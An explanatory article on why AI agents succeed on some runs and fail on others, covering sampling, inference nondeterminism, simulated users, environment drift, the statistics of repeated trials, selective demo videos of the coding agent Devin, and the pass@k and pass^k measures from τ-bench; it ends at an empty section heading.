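# Measuring the reliability of AI agents over repeated trials

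## Why the same agent succeeds on one run and fails on the next

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over several steps to complete a task. It might search a customer database, read the result, change an order and then write to the customer. An agent that completes a task correctly on one run can fail on the next, even with the same instructions and data. To measure how often this happens, reliability researchers run the same agent on the same task many times and compare the results.

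Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, did this with MedAgentBench, a set of clinical tasks in which an agent works with hospital records. One task called for recording a blood pressure of 118 over 77. On one run the agent filed "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure, the upper number. On another it filed 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, the lower number, and on another it filed 77 under the diastolic code. Nothing about the patient, the request or the software had changed. In three other tasks the agent placed a referral on four runs out of five. On the fifth it wrote a malformed request, repeated the same mistake when it tried again, and placed no referral. (The benchmark's grader failed all five runs, so even the four referrals were not successes.)

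The whole experiment consisted of 1,000 runs, five for each combination of 50 tasks, two models and two settings. At the more random setting, the larger model issued an order at least once on 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 of those, it issued an order on some runs but not others. The pass-or-fail verdict varied less often, changing between runs on 21 of the 50 tasks. Both models are small, with about four and eight billion parameters, and Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that a frontier model might show none of this variation. We can therefore infer little from these rates about the best current agents, although the causes of the variation are much more general.

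A *task* is an instruction together with a starting state, such as a particular set of patient records. A *trial* is one complete attempt at a task, always from the same starting state. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory and runs it in a loop. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) treats each pairing of a model with a scaffold as a separate agent. In its tests, the coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of a set of software problems with one scaffold and 34.9% with another.

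The *per-task success rate*, *p*, is the probability that a given agent succeeds on one trial of a given task. When *p* is between 0 and 1, the agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next even if nothing has changed. At *p* = 0.8, for example, it fails one trial in five on average.

### Sampling and temperature

The most obvious source of randomness is deliberate sampling. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. The software then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

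A setting called *temperature* controls how much the draw favours the leading candidates. If candidate *i* has score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

so a low temperature exaggerates the gaps between scores and a high one flattens them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case: a customer-support agent has four possible next actions, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

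| Next action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1 the agent usually looks up the order, but about one time in fifty it denies the customer's request outright. Squaring and adding the probabilities in a column gives the chance that two independent trials take the same action: 76% at temperature 0.5, 47% at temperature 1 and 32% at temperature 2. At the middle setting, then, two runs of this imaginary agent part ways at this one step more often than not. (A real model would spell out each action in several tokens, but the branching works the same way.)

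The random draws used in sampling come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output depends entirely on its starting value, or seed. Someone who controls the model, software, hardware and seed can therefore repeat a sampled run exactly. Customers of a commercial service rarely control all of these, and providers that offer a seed setting may promise only to try to reproduce the same output.

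Lowering the temperature to make runs more consistent can reduce an agent's ability to solve problems. When Bjarnason and colleagues cut the temperature of one coding model, DeepSWE-preview, from 1.0 to zero, the share of problems it solved with one of their scaffolds fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Devstral-2 showed no clear difference.

### Why output varies even at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Even so, the same prompt often produces different text on a shared server because of how the server does the arithmetic.

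Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A language model computes its scores from a very large number of such sums, and a different order of addition can change the scores' last digits.

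In ordinary text generation, the order of the additions changes because the set of requests changes. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up the sums. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the outcome looks random to them. Engineers commonly blame parallel hardware, where whichever part of the chip finishes first adds its share first. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this explanation fails here, because repeating the same computation on the same set of requests gives identical results down to the last bit.

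To measure the effect, the lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to the words giving Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The lab then replaced the relevant routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. The new routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of the lab's two deterministic versions.

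A change in the last digit matters only when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical noise has a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible effect on those with probabilities near 0 or 1. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a side experiment at temperature zero. They tested 12 combinations of model, prompt and seed setting, with 20 calls for each. When the server handled one request at a time, every combination gave 20 identical answers. With other traffic on the server, four of the 12 gave more than one answer. Answers to the prompt that asked for a single laboratory value never varied, while answers to open-ended clinical questions did. In the triage answers, the wording changed but the recommended action did not.

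Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that besides batching, the number and version of the graphics chips also change responses, most of all in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines prefix caching, in which a server reuses its earlier work on the opening part of a prompt. This can alter the arithmetic even when the server is handling only one request. The same paper cites a measurement in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed.

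Some serving software now offers a deterministic mode, such as the one described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), but users have to switch it on. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes identical prompts at temperature zero producing different text depending on the batch.

### How one early difference spreads

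"Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both acceptable answers from a chatbot, but an agent acts on what it writes, and each action determines what it sees next.

Bjarnason and colleagues recorded a case of this in their tests on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems in which automated tests check each fix. One task was to change Paginator, a component of the website framework Django. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to search for the Paginator class and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. The first run then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, while the second searched a whole directory. The searches returned different text, and each later step built on that text. The first run eventually inserted the new code in the wrong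 place, which broke the program, while the second solved the task.

That pair came from 60,000 trials covering three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, with ten trials of every task in each combination. Runs of the same task diverged early. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature zero, so the lower temperature delayed the divergence but didn't prevent it. The variation also didn't cancel out over 500 tasks. For a given agent and setting, the highest and lowest of the ten overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

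An agent's runs have more chances to diverge when a task requires more decisions. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday business software, found the most variation between runs on tasks that span several applications and the least on simple operations in one. It also found failures that did not depend on chance. On an expense-reimbursement task, the model Doubao scored 0.10 on all three runs, while Opus and Qwen each reached 0.80 at best, and Qwen could not repeat that score.

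### Users who answer differently

In many tasks, what the agent does next depends on another person's reply. A customer-service agent, for example, has to ask for an order number or explain a refund rule. Benchmarks usually replace the person with a *simulated user*, a second language model that plays the customer or employee. Its replies are normally sampled too, so an early difference between runs can come from either the agent or the simulated user.

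Researchers have tested how much the simulated user affects results by changing the model that plays it while keeping the agent the same. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the success rate of an agent built on GPT-4o differed by nearly nine percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. *UserProxyBench* (2026) did the same test with a newer agent, built on GPT-5.5, whose average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. The agent's pass rate dropped by about 52 points on average when the simulated user strayed from its assigned goal, but hardly changed when the user gave away information too early, which was a far more common mistake.

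A carefully built simulator seems to reduce the problem. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), another test with a GPT-5.5 agent, the main score had a standard deviation of only 2.2 points across simulated users, and a manual review judged four of 312 replies incorrect. The agent still scored 39.2 with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user and 44.5 with GPT-5.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users varied less than the people did, volunteered more information at the start, and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong. An agent's trials with a simulator may therefore vary less than its conversations with customers.

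### Environment drift

Replacing the simulated user changes the test conditions and therefore *p*. Outside the laboratory, conditions also change without anyone planning it, such as when a shop redesigns its returns page, a supplier renames a database field, or an AI company updates the model behind a service. This change over time in the websites, tools, data or models an agent depends on is called *environment drift*.

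When a log shows a success on Monday and a failure on Thursday, the cause can be either randomness or drift. Randomness is the variation among trials that start from the same state with the same *p*, whereas drift is a change in *p* itself. Suppose an agent books rooms through a website with *p* = 0.9, and a new booking form cuts that to 0.5. Ten trials before the change and ten after it would average about 0.7, which is wrong for both versions of the site. More trials reduce the uncertainty that comes from randomness, but they don't correct an average taken across two different environments.

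Randomness and drift can each come from the model or from its environment. A tool that times out on one request in a hundred, month after month, is an external source of randomness, while a provider replacing the model causes drift in the agent's own core. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed can't keep a webpage or a database row from changing. To test for randomness alone, they recommend freezing the environment or replaying recorded tool results, which the definition of a trial also requires.

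### Two measurements of run-to-run variation

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) removed drift by giving agents ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. The tools did jobs such as searching email and creating calendar events. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, attempted 19 office tasks ten times each at temperature 1.0. This produced 1,140 traces, or records of every tool call. The models are no longer current.

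Yagubyan compared every pair of runs using two scores. The first measures how similar the sequences of tools are, based on the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. It averaged 0.87, where 1 means identical. The second measures how much the arguments overlap, which are the details passed to each tool, such as a date or a search phrase. It averaged 0.69. So the agents mostly followed the same procedure but filled in the details differently. When runs differed, the first difference appeared in the first two steps about 60% of the time. Vague requests such as "What should I focus on this week?" produced much less agreement on arguments than precise ones did (0.52 against 0.72).

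Variation in the tool sequence was associated with failure, but variation in arguments had no significant relation to correctness. Agents were correct 90.2% of the time when the tool sequence was stable, with a similarity of at least 0.90, and 61.2% of the time when it was less stable. Part of this link comes from the scoring, because Yagubyan counted a run as correct only if the agent called every required tool. An agent that skips one on some runs therefore scores lower on both stability and correctness. The office tasks tolerated some variation in arguments, since a search for "alice" finds the same person as a search for "Alice". But the blood-pressure task consisted of choosing the arguments, and a different code made a different medical record.

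In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer from screenshots, using OSWorld, a benchmark of several hundred everyday computer tasks. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten trials and about 36% in all ten. It therefore succeeded on some trials and failed on others for about 42% of the tasks.

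The team then tried to remove the causes one at a time, with three trials per task. They ran three smaller models at temperature zero with the batch-proof arithmetic described above. For two of them, OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5, the share of tasks solved on all three trials rose by more than five points. For a Qwen model it fell from 22.2% to 16.6%, while average success on a single trial was 29.3%. With a deterministic agent and an identical desktop, the single-trial and all-three rates would be equal, so some of the remaining variation presumably came from the desktop, where a small difference in when a window loads can change a screenshot.

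Clearer instructions helped more consistently. One agent was told to "Make Times New Roman the default Font". It changed the default for the open document, a sensible reading, but the checker required the change to apply to all future documents. When an instruction allows several readings, an agent can follow different ones on different runs. The team had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions to spell out what the checker required, and corrected 25 of the 361 rewrites by hand. The share of tasks solved on all three trials rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for the GPT-5 agent, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi K2.5. Some of this gain came from tasks that had failed every time because the instructions left out a requirement, so not all of it reflects greater consistency. Giving agents a plan based on their own earlier trials had mixed results. After two rounds, the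 GPT-5 agent's share had risen from 57.6% to 65.1%, while Claude's was slightly lower than at the start.

Newer and stronger models vary less from run to run, at least on some work. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (October 2026) ran a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, three times each on tasks that ask for the root cause of a fault. Moving from Luna to Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only two to seven percentage points, depending on the method, but the share solved on some runs and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. With Luna, one method, a coding agent called Codex, scored 62%, 69% and 76% on three passes over the same cases.

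## What a single demonstration can and cannot show

A video of one successful run shows little about how often an agent succeeds, because its results vary from run to run. A well-known example is the launch of Devin, a coding agent from the start-up Cognition, on 12 March 2024. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) presented the agent through a series of demonstrations in which it built and published a website, fixed a bug in an open-source project, set up the training of another AI model, and worked on a paid job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers.

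Wu also reported the results of Cognition's test of Devin on a random quarter of SWE-bench, the larger set of software problems from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn. Devin solved 13.86% of the problems without help, far above the previous record of 1.96%, but failed on about six in seven. An agent with that success rate can still solve enough problems to fill a web page with videos of its successes.

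The Upwork video drew the most criticism. The software developer Carl Brown posted a rebuttal on the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, and 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* summarises the main points. The client had asked for detailed instructions for running an existing computer-vision model on a rented Amazon server. Cognition gave Devin only the opening sentence of the request and told it to "figure it out". Devin ran the model and wrote a report but didn't deliver the instructions. It also found and fixed an error in a file it had created itself. According to ITPro's *The world's 'first AI software engineer' isn't living up to expectations*, Brown did the job by hand in 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours on it. Cognition had not replied to ITPro's request for comment.

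So whether the video shows a success depends on whether we judge Devin by the client's request or by Cognition's shortened version. Another critic, the engineer Devansh, noticed the words "road damage" in the Upwork search box and concluded that Cognition had picked a job to suit Devin. As 80 Level points out, companies usually do choose their promotional examples. Even a complete success on a chosen example would have been little evidence of how Devin would do on the next job.

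### Three successes in twenty tasks

Devin became generally available in December 2024, which let outsiders choose its tasks. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), at the research company Answer.AI, gave it 20 tasks from their own work and reported the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*. The table groups those results by type of task.

| Type of task | Success | Inconclusive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
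| Create a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Do research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Change an existing project | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 14 |

In one of the successes, Devin copied data from the note-taking service Notion into a Google spreadsheet, which took about an hour but only a few minutes of a person's time. In one of the failures, a team member spent several hours trying to get a feature out of Devin, gave up, and wrote it without Devin in about 90 minutes. In an inconclusive case, Devin spent more than a day trying to deploy several applications in a way that the hosting service doesn't support.

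The team judged the results themselves, sometimes generously. They counted research notes for a chat bot as a success although the sample code was not fully correct. They also reported no repeated trials, so a task Devin could never do looks the same in the table as one it would have completed on the next attempt. Still, another early test had similar results. In *Testing Devin* (2024), a developer at Liquid AI describes giving Devin ten tasks on the company's chat application, at a cost of $212. Devin completed one and partly completed another.

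In Answer.AI's test, the agent succeeded at the first two tasks but at only one of the next 18. A team that stopped after two tasks would have reported a 100% success rate. If the three successes had been randomly distributed among the 20 tasks, the chance of the first two tasks both succeeding would have been about 1 in 63, so the early tasks were probably easier than the later ones.

### How much a run of successes proves

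We can put a number on how much a perfect record proves. Suppose an agent succeeds on all *n* trials of a task. If its per-task success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of this is $p^n$. The one-sided 95% lower limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{low}}^{\,n} = 0.05, \qquad p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

After one success in one trial, the limit is just 0.05. In other words, an agent that fails 19 times out of 20 would still produce this result 5% of the time, so the result can't rule that agent out at the usual standard of evidence. (This isn't the same as a 95% probability that *p* is above the limit, which would also depend on what we believed about the agent beforehand.)

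| Successes in a row | Lower limit on *p* | Highest plausible failure rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 95% | – |
| 5 | 0.55 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.86 | 14% | 15% |
| 59 | 0.95 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 0.99 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

An agent that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials could still have a failure rate of about one in seven. Showing with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 95% takes 59 straight successes, and showing that it is at least 99% takes 299. If one failure is allowed, showing a success rate of at least 95% takes 93 trials. Even an agent with a true success rate of 99% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure.

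The last column of the table is a shortcut known as the *rule of three*. Let *q* be the failure rate, so that $p = 1 - q$. The limit is then the value of *q* for which

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad n\ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small *q*, $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$, which gives $q \approx 3/n$. This approximation is poor for five trials and very good for 59. After *n* trials without a failure, failure rates of up to about 3/*n* remain plausible, so testers can't rule out rare catastrophes simply by running an agent and waiting.

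All of these numbers assume that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same, and agent tests often break these assumptions. If an agent runs 20 times in one afternoon and every run relies on the same search service, the 20 successes may show only that the service was working that afternoon. Environment drift can also make last month's trials irrelevant to this month's agent.

If the claim is about an agent's work in general, the tasks have to be a random sample of that work. The *p* in the formula is then the average success rate over all such tasks, and each trial should use a newly drawn task. Answer.AI's first two tasks don't seem to have been typical even of its own later ones. If we treat its 20 tasks, three of which were clear successes, as a random sample of some larger body of work, the two-sided 95% range for the success rate is about 3% to 38%. That range is wide,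 but it excludes the success rate expected of the dependable software engineer that the launch videos suggested. It includes the 13.86% that Cognition had reported, although the tasks and the version of Devin were different.

### Choosing which run to show

The lower limit of 0.05 after one success assumes that the trial would have been counted whether it succeeded or failed. Promotional videos don't meet this condition, because the company can discard a recording of a failed attempt and try again.

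Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* = 0.2 and a company films ten attempts. The probability that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the company has an 89% chance of recording at least one success. The probability of at least one success in *k* trials is called any-attempt success, or pass@*k*. Even with *p* = 0.05, the company would have a 40% chance of recording a success in ten attempts.

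This makes the video much weaker evidence. On a single trial announced in advance, an agent with *p* = 0.9 is 4.5 times as likely to succeed as the agent with *p* = 0.2, so a success is a fair reason to think that we are watching the better one. After ten filmed attempts, the better agent almost certainly has a recording of a success, and the worse one has an 89% chance of having one. The better agent is then only 1.12 times as likely to produce a video, so the video hardly helps us tell the two apart.

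Choosing among tasks has a similar effect. If an agent always succeeds on one type of job in five and always fails on the rest, a company can film the good type in a single take. The video accurately shows a job the agent does reliably, but it misleads anyone who assumes the agent would succeed at the other types too. No public count exists of how many jobs or attempts Cognition tried before it filmed the Upwork video, so viewers can't correct for either kind of selection.

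A company that wanted its demonstration to count as evidence could let outsiders choose the tasks, announce the number of attempts beforehand and publish every result. Cognition's benchmark test came closer to this than its videos did, because it used a random sample of problems that other people had collected.

### Many trials of one task

Repeated trials of a task measure *p* for that task but provide little evidence about other tasks, because the trials share whatever makes the task easy or hard. Husain and colleagues found that tasks similar to their early successes failed, and they could see no pattern that predicted which tasks would work.

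Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks ten times each and succeeds on 100 of the 200 trials. The usual measure of uncertainty is the *standard error*, the typical distance between a measured average and the true one. For 200 independent trials it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points. But suppose the agent succeeded every time on ten of the tasks and failed every time on the other ten. Nine out of ten trials of each task then added nothing, and the experiment contains only 20 independent results. The correct standard error is 11.2 points, more than three times as large.

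*Clustered standard errors* handle this by treating related results as a group. Let $s_i$ be the score of trial *i* (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), $\bar{s}$ the average score and *n* the total number of trials. For each cluster *c*, which here means all the trials of one task, we add up the differences from the average before squaring them:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

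In the example, each successful task contributes ten differences of +0.5, which add up to +5, and each failed task contributes −5. The 20 squares add up to 500, and dividing the square root of 500 by 200 gives 0.112. If successes and failures were mixed at random within every task, the differences would mostly cancel before squaring, and the formula would give about 3.5 points again. The method therefore requires no assumption about how closely the trials of a task resemble one another. It does require a reasonable number of clusters, and it doesn't work with only one, because even a thousand trials of a single task can't show how much success varies between tasks.

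Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for language model tests whose questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. On some popular tests, the clustered errors were more than three times as large as ordinary standard errors. So with 200 trials in total, running 200 different tasks once each usually gives a better estimate of average success than running 20 tasks ten times each. Repeated trials are still needed to find out whether the agent is consistent on each task.

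Different tasks can form clusters too. Three of Answer.AI's 14 failures involved nbdev, a programming tool the company relies on, which Devin couldn't work out how to use. These are closer to one finding about nbdev than to three independent failures, and a company that doesn't use nbdev might have seen fewer failures.

### What researchers have measured of Devin since

Answer.AI's result is now dated. Later measurements mostly count *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Maintainers accept a pull request by merging it.

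In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) examined 2,252 of Devin's pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. All were in public projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub bookmarks) and had received a review or comment from someone other than their creator. Maintainers merged 61.6% of them, and the rate rose by about 0.8 percentage points a week. They merged only 45.6% of Devin's bug fixes, compared with 83.0% of those by OpenAI's Codex. Pinna and colleagues warn that their significance tests don't account for pull requests being clustered by project, so a few projects that accept or reject nearly everything could make differences between agents look more certain than they are.

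Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) reported that 67% of Devin's pull requests were merged, up from 34% a year earlier. The newest figure, from the *Devin* page on Amplifying's site tracking coding agents, is 70.4%, or 58,822 merged out of 83,590 public pull requests between 24 August and 18 October 2026. The three sources cover different sets of projects, so the differences between their figures don't measure Devin's progress, but the two that follow Devin over time both found improvement.

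With 83,590 independent results, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points. However, 1,220 people opened the 12,600 pull requests in a recent sample of Devin's work, about ten each. One person's requests probably resemble each other, so the true margin is larger.

More seriously, a merged change isn't necessarily correct. Amplifying found that 86.9% of merged requests had no review on GitHub before merging. Rejection isn't clear evidence of failure either. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers several coding agents, including Devin, and reports that only 35.7% of rejected requests reflected a clear failure by the agent, while another 33.1% had no visible reason for the rejection. Among merged requests, 15.4% had needed explicit help from a reviewer, through feedback or direct changes to the code. The merge rate therefore depends on both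 the agent's performance and the habits of the people who use it.

None of these figures measures *p* for any task, since a pull request is normally a single attempt at a job that nobody repeats from the same starting state. They do show that Devin now produces a large amount of work that people accept. However, Cognition writes in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) that its experience with Devin suggests software engineering by agents "remains far from solved", because models still struggle to infer what users want and people have to step in.

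### Comparisons that reverse

Comparing two agents on one run each can give the wrong order, even when they attempt the same tasks. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Codex and a rival agent that searches the data with database queries each made three passes over the same 90 fault-diagnosis cases, both using the weaker model, Luna. Codex scored between 62% and 76%, and the rival between 66% and 71%. A single run of each could have put Codex nine points behind or ten points ahead. Averaged over three passes, the two were almost level, at 68.9% for Codex and 68.5% for the rival.

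With the stronger model, Sol, Codex scored between 86.7% and 87.8% and the rival between 81.1% and 85.6%, so Codex came out ahead whichever passes one compared. A single pass can therefore be enough to rank two agents on a fixed set of cases, but only if the gap between them is larger than the variation between passes, and measuring that variation takes more than one pass. Even an order that is stable on these 90 cases could change on a different set. Clustered standard errors are meant to capture that uncertainty.

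### When one success is enough

One success proves that *p* is greater than zero. When Devin copied the Notion data into a spreadsheet, it showed that an agent could read the documentation for two services, guide a person through the setup and deliver a working result. Until an agent had been seen to do this, it was reasonable to doubt that one could. A hundred later failures wouldn't change the fact that Devin did it once, but they would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to pay for it.

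Sometimes all that matters is whether an agent can do a task at all. Suppose an agent writes a mathematical proof in a formal language. If a proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step follows from the axioms and the steps before it, the theorem is proved. It doesn't matter how many attempts failed, whether the agent could do it again, or whether someone picked out the best attempt. An agent with *p* = 0.01 would be useless for handling refunds, but it has a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof in 299 attempts, and the checker will identify it.

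This works only if the check is very accurate. Suppose we replace the proof checker with a test that accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. With *p* = 0.01, we would expect 10,000 attempts to produce 100 correct answers, all of which pass, and 9,900 wrong ones, of which 495 pass. Only about one in six accepted answers would be correct. With *p* = 0.9, more than 99% would be correct, so a less reliable agent needs a more accurate check.

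The check also has to test for the right thing. A proof checker confirms the formal statement it receives, but a person still has to make sure that statement expresses the intended theorem. The Upwork video had a similar weakness, since Devin produced working output for a request that differed from the client's. In another of Answer.AI's tasks, Devin made a colour theme for a web page that looked right at first. When a team member tried to change the colours, they found that the theme did nothing and the page was showing its default colours.

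Checking afterwards also helps little when the attempt itself has consequences. A mathematician who discards 298 failed proofs loses only the money spent on computing, but when an agent sends a customer's refund to the wrong account, the money has already moved by the time anyone checks.

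## τ-bench: measuring success on every attempt

Programmers can often tolerate a model that fails most of the time, because they can test its code before relying on it. The usual measure for coding is any-attempt success, or pass@*k*. It became standard through HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems described in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). Each problem has several unit tests, which run the code on particular inputs and check the results against the right answers. A solution counts as correct if it passes all of them.

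OpenAI tested Codex, an early model (not the later coding agent of the same name). Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each, and when it generated 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 70.2% of the problems. The paper gives three example problems on which a single sample succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Even for the problem with probability 0.005, 100 samples have a 39% chance of including a correct one.

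HumanEval is far too easy for today's models, but researchers still use its method of estimating pass@*k*. Earlier researchers drew *k* samples per problem and checked whether any passed, which gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and used them to estimate the chance that at least one of a smaller set of *k* samples would pass.

### A test for customer service

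In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring all-attempt success, or pass^*k* (read "pass hat *k*"), the probability that all *k* trials of a task succeed. The measure suits work such as airline bookings, where an agent can't rebook a passenger 100 times and keep the best result. The team worked at Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, and its benchmark has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline.

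Each setting has a database, a set of tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy that the agent must follow. A simulated user, played by GPT-4 in the original version, has private instructions about what the customer wants. In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent can't do both. Under her instructions, Davis prefers whichever saves more money but wants to hear both amounts. The correct result is to return the bottle for $54.04 and tell her that the exchange would have saved $41.64.

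When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one the task requires and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. This is a *final-state check*, which examines the records an agent leaves behind and ignores how the conversation went. It works only if the task has exactly one correct outcome, so the team ran an agent on the draft tasks, read the transcripts to find ambiguities and rewrote the user's instructions. They eventually ran every shop task more than 40 times. The check still misses some policy violations. For example, an agent would pass even if it broke the shop's policy by returning the bottle without first asking Davis to confirm.

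In the main experiment, the team set the agent's temperature to zero and the simulated user's to 1. Much of the variation between trials therefore came from the simulated user wording the same request differently. The best agent, built on GPT-4o, succeeded on 61.2% of trials in the shop and 35.2% at the airline. Its pass^8 in the shop was below 25%.

The team also read 40 failed shop conversations and attributed 36 of the failures to the agent. In just over half the 36, the agent filled in a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong information. In a quarter, it made the wrong decision. For example, one customer wanted to exchange two items, but the agent exchanged the first separately, which used up the only exchange the shop allows. In most of the rest, the agent completed only part of a request that had several parts.

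### Estimating the three measures

For a task with per-task success rate *p*, the table gives the three measures and how to estimate each from *c* successes in *n* trials. $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

| Measure | True value for one task | Estimate from *c* successes in *n* trials |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt success (pass@1) | $p$ | $c/n$ |
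| Any-attempt success (pass@*k*) | $1-(1-p)^k$ | $1-\binom{n-c}{k}\big/\binom{n}{k}$ |
| All-attempt success (pass^*k*) | $p^k$ | $\binom{c}{k}\big/\binom{n}{k}$ |

The last estimate is the probability that *k* trials picked at random from those recorded were all successes. Suppose an agent succeeds on six trials out of eight. There are 70 ways to pick four trials from the eight and 15 ways to pick four from the six successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.214. The estimate of pass@4 is 1, because only two trials failed and any four must therefore include a success.

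Raising the observed rate of 0.75 to the fourth power gives 0.316, which is too high on average. This calculation is equivalent to picking four trials with replacement, so the same successful trial can be picked more than once, and each repeat counts as another success.

In a smaller example, *p* is 0.5, so the true pass^2 is 0.25, and we run two trials. We see zero, one or two successes with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Squaring the observed rate gives 0, 0.25 and 1 in these cases, which averages 0.375. The formula in the table gives 0, 0 and 1, which averages the correct 0.25. For pass@*k*, the shortcut gives values that are too low. Averaging over many tasks doesn't cancel the error, because it has the same sign on all of them.

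The formulas require at least *k* trials per task. With exactly *k* trials, the estimate of pass^*k* for a task can only be 0 or 1, so it is worth running more.

### Why the average success rate is not enough

Pass^*k* can't be calculated from average first-attempt success alone. An agent that solves each task 60% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.60, and so does an agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest. The first agent's pass^8 is $0.6^8$, or about 0.017, while the second's is 0.60.

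If *a* is the average success rate, pass^*k* lies between $a^k$ and *a*. It equals $a^k$ when all tasks are equally hard for the agent, and *a* when the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest. GPT-4o's average of 61.2% in the shop was compatible with any pass^8 from 2% to 61%. The measured value was a little under 25%, which means that its success rate differed a lot between tasks, with success close to certain on many tasks but not on many others.

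pass^8 is the chance of succeeding at the same task eight times in a row, though people sometimes read it as the chance of completing any eight jobs. If eight customers arrive with randomly chosen requests, both of our imaginary agents have a 1.7% chance of satisfying all eight, and each fails about 400 of every 1,000 such customers. The second agent's higher pass^8 makes it the better one to employ only if its owner finds out which tasks it fails and sends those to a person.

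### Scores since 2024

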